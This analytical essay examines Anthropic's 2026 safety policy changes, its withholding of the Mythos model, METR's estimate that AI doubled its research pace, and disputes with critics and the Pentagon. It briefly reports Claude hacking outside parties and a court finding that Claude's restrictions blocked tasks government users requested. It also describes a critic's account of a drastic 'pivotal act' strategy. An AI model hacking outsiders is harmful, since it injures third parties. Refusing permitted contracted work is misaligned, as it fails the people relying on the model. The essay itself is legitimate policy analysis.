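In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold originally covered models that could significantly help expert teams. It now covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new definition is clearer and seems harder to meet.

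Version 3.4, in July, reduced staff access to unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Now at least 200 employees must be able to, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

The most important amendments concern the threshold for automated AI research. Under the July definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold.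 Doubling the rate would produce two years of gains in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The threshold depends on the overall rate of progress. If AI made research much faster while progress from other sources slowed down, the overall pace might not change, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. The definition also limits Anthropic's promises to delay when it leads or when all its competitors are careful, because those promises apply only to models beyond the threshold.

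## What Anthropic did when it had a lead

If competition stops a lab from being careful, the lab should become more careful when its rivals fall behind. Anthropic had two chances to do this in 2026. In the spring it held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, while it believed it was several months ahead. In November it briefly had the highest-scoring public model, and it told investors that it had met its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

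### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to the post by Dario Amodei that Constantin reported. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they would have some time to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers got a comparable tool.

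On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Amodei said Anthropic had waited until its protections against hacking were stronger.

Amodei counts the whole period from February to June as time given up for safety. That is probably too generous, because every lab needs some time to test a finished model and prepare it for sale. The roughly two months between the April announcement and the June release most clearly reflect caution.

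He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic's broader measure, AECI, gives a similar figure. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on AECI, and Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that trend, which is roughly five months of progress (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years).

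Both figures compare Mythos with a trend rather than with the best rival model. A lab that starts behind its rivals can rise above its own trend and still only match them. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index and might now have caught up. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic led by several months in exploiting flaws, but much weaker evidence that it did in general ability.

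Epoch's distinction also affects how useful the delay was. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that is mainly better at exploiting flaws helps them less than Anthropic hoped. They could still use it to see which flaws are urgent, and keeping it from attackers matters more. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, so the defenders' head start lasted about half a year from April, or less if another developer reached that level sooner.

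OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. These releases are some of the better evidence for the race to the top, since Google started with cybersecurity defenders, much as Anthropic had in Project Glasswing. But the US government was involved in both releases, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

### Other explanations for the delay

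Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. Todd pointed out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A larger model needs more computing power for each answer, and Anthropic had to divide its supply between customers and research.

The company's later accounts offer some indirect support. Rijo reported that expensive short-term computing contracts helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. A company with plenty of spare capacity would not have paid those prices. But the spending came after Fable 5 went on sale, so it is poor evidence of what kept Mythos off the market in April. It also shows that Anthropic could get more computing power when it was willing to pay.

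A capacity shortage does not explain Anthropic's choice of users very well either. A company short of capacity can raise prices or ration use, and has no particular reason to choose people who defend software.

Anthropic may also have gained commercially from restricting access. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and the organisations in Project Glasswing might become large customers. Competitors also find it harder to study or imitate a model they cannot use. These benefits are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that they motivated the decision. Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, which suggests that the danger was not mostly marketing.

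The evidence that Anthropic could afford to wait is stronger. After Mythos Preview, it released Opus 4.7, a weaker model, so it still had something new to sell. Todd estimates that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Anthropic surely gave up some sales, but Amodei has not given a figure.

Anthropic most likely chose who got the model first out of caution, and limited capacity meant it gave up less by waiting to release it. It gave the model to defenders first, added safeguards against hacking and then released it, as one would expect if its stated reason was true.

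On the constrained-actor account, Anthropic acted as a careful lab would, using part of its lead for safety while staying at the frontier. It was not obliged to do so. The RSP's lead condition, which requires Anthropic to delay if no competitor is close, covers only models past the threshold for automated AI research. Until 10 November, the company's share-offering documents said that it had not designated any current model as past that threshold.

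Some of the same facts also fit the charge that Anthropic was racing. Anthropic kept Mythos from customers, but its own researchers could use Mythos-class models from February. If AI speeds up AI research, a lab that uses its best model privately gives up revenue but keeps the advantage that matters most in a race. Anthropic also withdrew its pause commitment in the month it first had Mythos-class models. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, though it looks bad, because staff had been reading drafts of the new policy for months. The private use is a more serious concern, and it became harder to dismiss in November.

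### METR's estimate that progress had doubled

METR examined Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

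METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for an industry slowdown while METR was still doing its research.

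The main measurement came from AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the result depended heavily on METR's choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would mean that some of the measured acceleration was not real.

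METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's recent internal models. A lab that holds back its best models can therefore look slower to the public than it is.

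Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Withholding it is a sensible precaution if the danger is a faster race, but a company protecting its lead would also withhold it.

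Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. It did this midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have been the most direct test of whether Anthropic was using its advantage for safety. If Anthropic wanted credit for doing so, it had a strong reason to let METR finish.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the acceleration is more dramatic than a doubling sounds. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. In the RSP's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If compute still contributes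 only its usual threefold improvement, better methods have to contribute a 27-fold one, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3).

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone brings diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, where researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the speed at which methods improve requires nine times as much effective labour (3²). She estimates that this tripling required four to nine times as much labour at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

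These figures are rough, and they assume that labour and compute matter equally. Researchers would need a larger boost if labour matters less than compute, and a smaller one if it matters more. Self-reports are also unreliable, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But if Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic's private access to its best models is worth far more than a few months of sales.

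### Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold

Anthropic meets the RSP's threshold if it either observes or expects a doubled pace of progress. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

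*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how narrow the difference was. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra concluded from METR's later findings that it had done so by November.

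Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the system card and the 10 November statement are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

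Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. It could have waited for more benchmark results, which arrive only after the research that produced them. It made the declaration once the threat of a long pause was gone, which supports Karnofsky's argument that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. A critic could reply that the declaration was easy because it required Anthropic to do so little.

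The announcement was less impressive. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public had to learn of the decision from an amended share prospectus. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Applying the lead condition

Version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since July, contains the lead condition that applied in November. Anthropic had a duty to delay only if two things were true.

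| What the condition requires | Evidence in November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently | It had met the threshold through expected progress, but judged Mythos 5.2 to be below it | Arguable |
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | OpenAI drew level on Epoch's index within days | Not met |

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. This definition is awkward because one of the two ways to meet the threshold is a faster pace across the company, which is not a property of any single model. On a literal reading, Anthropic had met the threshold without having a highly capable model.

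The condition also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the company expected its next models to double the pace of progress, at least one of them would presumably qualify. But the RSP does not define "imminently". The same ambiguity affects outside review, which Anthropic has to arrange only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it or a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that any model it expects to contribute to the doubled pace counts as highly capable.

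The second requirement is easier to judge. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the general version of Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, it scored 174 on Epoch's index, compared with 169 for the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had reported in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap was worth about four months of progress.

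The lead lasted eight days. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Google was close too. Artificial Analysis had ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index at the end of October. In November it ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

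A general index does not measure how well a model automates research, so OpenAI could match Anthropic on benchmarks and still be far behind at using AI to build AI. But the lead condition requires clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, and a near-tie is evidence against that. Mowshowitz also thinks METR's findings are consistent with OpenAI's statements about its own progress. The condition therefore did not require Anthropic to delay, and Anthropic did not break the RSP by continuing.

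### Whether any ordinary lead could qualify

The condition is so strict that Anthropic could hold first place for years without ever having to delay. For example, if "soon" means within six months and the nearest rival is always four months behind, the condition would never be met, even though Anthropic could stop for two months each time and still be ahead.

Anthropic would also struggle to find the evidence the condition requires, because it would have to know what its competitors were about to finish. Labs keep their strongest models private, so a public ranking shows where a competitor was some time ago. In November, OpenAI presumably had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready while Fable 5.2 led Epoch's index.

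The standard of proof is also higher for starting a delay than for ending one. Anthropic has to delay only if there is clear evidence that it has a lead, but it may resume once it no longer believes that it has a significant one. A rumour about a rival's progress might therefore be enough to end a delay.

A defender can say the condition is meant for a more extreme case. If one lab's research begins to accelerate and its rivals' does not, its lead will grow quickly. For example, if Anthropic were four months ahead and moved at twice its rivals' pace for a year, it would gain an extra twelve months of progress at the old rate, and its lead would grow to sixteen months. The evidence of a lead might then be clear, and a long delay would do the most good.

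That is a reasonable purpose for the rule, but rivals use AI in their research too, so they may accelerate at the same time. The rule also doesn't cover shorter leads, when a brief delay would still be useful. Anthropic could promise to use a fixed share of any lead it believes it has for safety work, such as two months of a four-month lead.

The events of November show why such a promise is risky. A lab that relied on Epoch's index on 11 November would have begun a two-month delay and been level with OpenAI within a week. It would then have fallen behind but probably stayed at the frontier, since Google and OpenAI had both recovered from delays of that length. Outside evaluators with access to several labs could reduce the risk by telling each one whether a competitor was close. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access is possible, and Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's Sam Altman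 supports it in principle.

### The delay to the next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted time to improve its protection against theft and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

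Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects. It introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

Anthropic had told investors about a similar delay before the announcement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new model to guard against theft, and warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. This was probably the same delay, though the two accounts do not confirm it. If it was, Anthropic made the decision before OpenAI caught up on Epoch's index and did not reverse it afterwards.

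That is strong evidence for the constrained-actor account. The RSP did not require the delay, and Anthropic kept to the delay when it no longer had a clear lead. A company that dropped every precaution under pressure would have started training in November. The decision also makes a promise of short pauses look more practical than Anthropic suggested, since the company evidently believes it can stop one kind of work alone for six weeks and remain competitive. This does not contradict its argument for withdrawing the pause commitment, which was mainly about pauses that might last years.

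People who believe Anthropic is racing can point to the work that continued during the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted that the delay did not cover all of Anthropic's research and development. METR had found that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so postponing one large training run leaves much of the cause in place. The 14-day wait addresses the cause more directly, because it interrupts the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, but Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during those two weeks.

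Critics can also use the prospectus to question Anthropic's motives. Mowshowitz read the original filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. On that reading, Anthropic is using competition to justify an activity that Amodei considers among the most dangerous. If Anthropic believes that justification, it will find slowing automated research much harder than postponing a training run or a product.

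Neither episode is a perfect test, because in both Anthropic could be careful without giving up its most important advantage. It delayed sales of Mythos while its staff could use the model, and it delayed pretraining while other research continued. A harder test would be for Anthropic to limit its own use of AI in research for months, not days, while it was ahead. The January decision will be an easier test. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

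## The dispute over Anthropic's record as a whole

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment and took Gulf money, but it also held back Mythos and gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop two contract terms. In October 2026 a critic and Dario Amodei each listed what the company had done over the previous year and drew opposite conclusions.

### The leaked bill

The argument began with a draft federal law on AI safety. Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices, and someone passed it to the press. The draft would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, based on an independent evaluator's assessment.

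Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wanted Congress to override state law only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft so that states clearly kept a role. He defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse, though he agreed the government must be able to use the power when needed.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that going to court first suits ordinary hazards such as unsafe workplaces. If a model could do irreversible harm, he wrote, the government should block it first and argue afterwards. He added that the lab would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Anthropic seemed to him to be putting its business interests first. He thought the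 bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The bill matters a great deal for the competitive-necessity defence because a lab that says competition prevents it from being careful should want a law that requires every lab to be careful. Cimino's best point was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation, so a bill without that concession might not pass. But Anthropic's opening offer was already a compromise, and negotiators usually weaken opening offers.

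### Calvin's nine items

On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things that troubled him. Amodei replied on X two days later.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business |
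| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| It withdrew its pause commitment | Necessary for flexibility |
| It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on internal use of its models | Necessary for flexibility |
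| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, then walked this back | Could have been handled better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after an AI agreement at the White House | Could have been handled better |
| It circulated the draft bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three items. According to Mowshowitz, though, he seemed to think the right number of mistakes for a company was more than zero. He also said the first four items came before his September call for the industry to slow down.

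"Ordinary business" is an awkward defence against the charge that Anthropic behaves like any other lab. It works for chips and computing power, which every frontier developer needs, but less well for automated research, which Amodei considers especially dangerous. The dates also do little to support his case, since Anthropic kept using AI to speed up its research after September.

The remark about second place is the most extreme form of the competitive-necessity defence. If a lab can do nothing for safety unless it leads, it can justify almost anything that keeps it in the lead. But Anthropic's own history suggests that a lab can contribute to safety without leading. Its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4 when it published the first safety framework, so if it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, it did so without having the leading model.

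### Amodei's nine costly decisions

Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer, and argued that they "far outweigh" Calvin's list. He acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. The last column below lists some obvious possibilities, which are not findings.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Another possible motive |
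|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, and other state laws | Political risk while regulation was unpopular | Rivals would have to meet standards Anthropic already met |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Lost customers, since rivals use the safeguards as a selling point against it | Less legal risk |
| Holding back Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Scarce computing power, publicity |
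| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its proposals for regulation | Probably some political goodwill | Influence over future rules |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract and other defence work | Reputation among staff and customers |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Probably some political goodwill | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms | Revenue | Making it harder for competitors to copy Claude |
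| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time, and evidence for critics to use | Reputation |
| Giving a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | The stock | Goodwill before the share offering |

Some of these decisions are more impressive than others. Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. He also said that the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, so those safeguards served a practical purpose.

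SB 53 also complicates the comparison between the lists because it bears on both. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Amodei counts Anthropic's support for the law as a sacrifice, while Calvin counts the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with it as a retreat. Both can be right, because a company that faces penalties for breaking its written promises has a reason to promise less.

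### The dispute with the Pentagon

When the dispute began, the Pentagon was already using Claude for research and intelligence analysis, including in Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

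In February, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, which prevents military contractors from using Claude in defence work. Anthropic also lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, and 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions. Anthropic later told investors that the government's actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

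Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order meant that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to avoid unrelated business with the company.

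Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The fear had some basis, because the court found that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

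By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many of its systems relied on the model. Citing the BBC, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI in the meantime.

This refusal is the strongest item on Amodei's list. Anthropic refused even though it knew this would be expensive and the government had threatened it in public. A lab that cared only about its position would probably have accepted the terms, as Google did in April. Anthropic stayed at the frontier and its valuation more than doubled over the next three months, so it could evidently afford the loss.

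But the refusal was narrow, because Anthropic had objected to machines choosing targets without human control and to domestic surveillance, not to helping the military fight. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said he did not know whether the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

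The refusal also did not keep AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Anthropic's rivals took its business rather than adopting its standard. The episode is therefore better evidence that Anthropic has good character than that its strategy works.

### The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped this by refusing to sell to any company more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time.

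Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the state and help its intelligence services. It also said that customers subject to that law could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The second reason is partly commercial, but it would also apply if Anthropic cared only about keeping powerful AI away from an authoritarian government.

Unlike the dispute with the Pentagon, this refusal has not led to a public confrontation or a reversal. Constantin reported that in October 2026 Amodei still counted it among the company's sacrifices. The refusal probably delayed Chinese developers only a little, since they have strong models of their own.

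### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November, the argument spread beyond people who work on AI safety. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that people must reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

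The record supports some of the critics' accusations better than others. Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges, but it did so "quietly" only in 2025. It announced and defended the much larger change of February 2026. The draft bill supports the accusation that Anthropic lobbied for self-serving regulation, but Anthropic's support for a stronger SB 53 is evidence against it.

The claim about safety branding is fair. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Daniela Amodei praised the company's "safety-first" culture at the Nasdaq hours before its shares began trading. But a company can use its reputation to attract investors and still deserve that reputation.

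The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is harder to judge, because the signatories don't say what would count as one. If they mean that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, they need a comparison, and the statement has none. If they mean that no company should build self-improving AI under present conditions, then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fail. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the statement challenges the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. That explains why the organisers singled out Anthropic, but a lab could close the gap without making anyone safer, simply by promising less.

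Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This restates the race-to-the-top argument and does not address the specific accusations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Someone could believe this about even the most careful lab if it were also the furthest ahead.

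### Soares and the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, one of the signatories, published a fuller argument under his username in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He starts from the defence that labs cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He isn't sure whether those grounds make it right to build a technology that threatens everyone, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

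Under this argument, the constrained-actor account may be right that a lab cannot stop alone, but nobody forces the lab to describe the danger vaguely or ask for weak laws. Soares cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

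One interview is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, and few members of the public read one.

The standard of doing everything in one's power is too demanding if taken literally. No company meets it on any issue, and a critic could always name one more speech to give or another million dollars to spend on lobbying. A more usable standard would judge a lab by whether it pushes as hard for binding rules as it does for customers, and whether the rules it wants would constrain its own most profitable work. The draft bill would do little to constrain Anthropic's most profitable work.

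### The calls to pace the frontier

Amodei's position changed during 2026. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January essay, Mowshowitz concluded that Amodei was committed to racing and had ruled out doing much about it because others would go ahead regardless. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

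The November proposals are a much better answer to Soares than the draft bill. They would let the government stop training, while the draft bill would only let it ask a court to block a finished model. Their waiting period would also slow the research that Calvin complained about. Cimino had said in October that some of the September ideas were too new for Anthropic to know whether or how to write them into law. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic was still offering Congress a weaker bill after its chief executive had said publicly that the situation called for more.

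Critics also noticed the timing. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic filed to sell shares only weeks after the September essay. A call for a slowdown could be good publicity for a company that markets itself as responsible, but it is an odd message for investors who are paying for growth. If Congress takes up Amodei's proposals, the parts that Anthropic's lobbyists fight for will help show whether he meant them.

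### Why the two lists cannot settle the argument

Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's, but there is no common measure for comparing them. Comparing them by dollar value gives absurd results. If Anthropic's stock contribution is 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, some 240 times as much as the Pentagon contract. Yet giving away shares does not make any model safer or set Anthropic back in the race. A delay of a few weeks might cost much less money and still matter far more.

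The 18 items would best be measured by how much each raised or lowered the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody knows those amounts. The items also overlap. Calvin's items on the chip team, computing deals and research spending all reflect one decision to compete at the frontier, which is therefore counted three times. Amodei's essay, his support for state laws and his support for export controls are all part of one effort to influence policy.

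Each man also chose which items to list. Amodei left out the Gulf investment, and Calvin left out the Pentagon dispute. A company of more than 5,000 people makes hundreds of decisions a year that affect safety, and a motivated reader could find nine good or nine bad ones at almost any lab. It would be fairer for someone neutral to list every decision of a certain kind, such as every model release or every position on a bill, before anyone had judged them.

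*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is by an early Anthropic employee who led an internal research infrastructure team and left in about August. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But Zarkesh argues that people who think their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. If that is right, proof of Amodei's sincerity would not rebut the charge that Anthropic is racing.

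### Explanations that fit any decision

Anthropic's defenders can describe every compromise as forced by competitors and every refusal as evidence of the company's character, while its critics can describe every compromise as evidence of its character and every refusal as marketing. Neither explanation can be tested, because both fit whatever Anthropic does.

If a careful lab had a 60% chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms and a racing lab had a 20% chance, a refusal would be three times as likely from a careful lab. Someone who began at even odds that Anthropic is a careful lab should then be 75% confident after its refusal. By the same figures, a careful lab had a 40% chance of signing and a racing lab had an 80% chance, so the same person should have dropped to 33% if Anthropic had signed.

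The defender wants to say that signing would have proved nothing because even a careful lab would almost certainly have given in, but doesn't accept that this makes a careful lab less likely to refuse. If a careful lab had a 90% chance of signing, it had only a 10% chance of refusing. A racing lab's chance of refusing is still 20%, so the refusal would count against the defender's own view. The critic has the reverse problem. If a racing lab would probably have refused for the publicity, then signing would have been a sign of good character, which no critic would have accepted.

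Anyone who wants to learn from the record has to say beforehand what each kind of lab would do. Decisions that look the same on either reading, such as publishing a long system card, should hardly change anyone's mind. A sacrifice is more informative if it brings no publicity, or if the company gives up some of its lead and not only money. The Pentagon refusal brought plenty of publicity, but also a punishment that a company looking for cheap advertising would have tried to avoid.

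In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead on safety research. In this account, Anthropic would then use stronger AI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use. If Anthropic reaches that point with a six-month lead, or continues past it without pausing, CA23 will have been wrong about something important.

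### Mowshowitz's verdict

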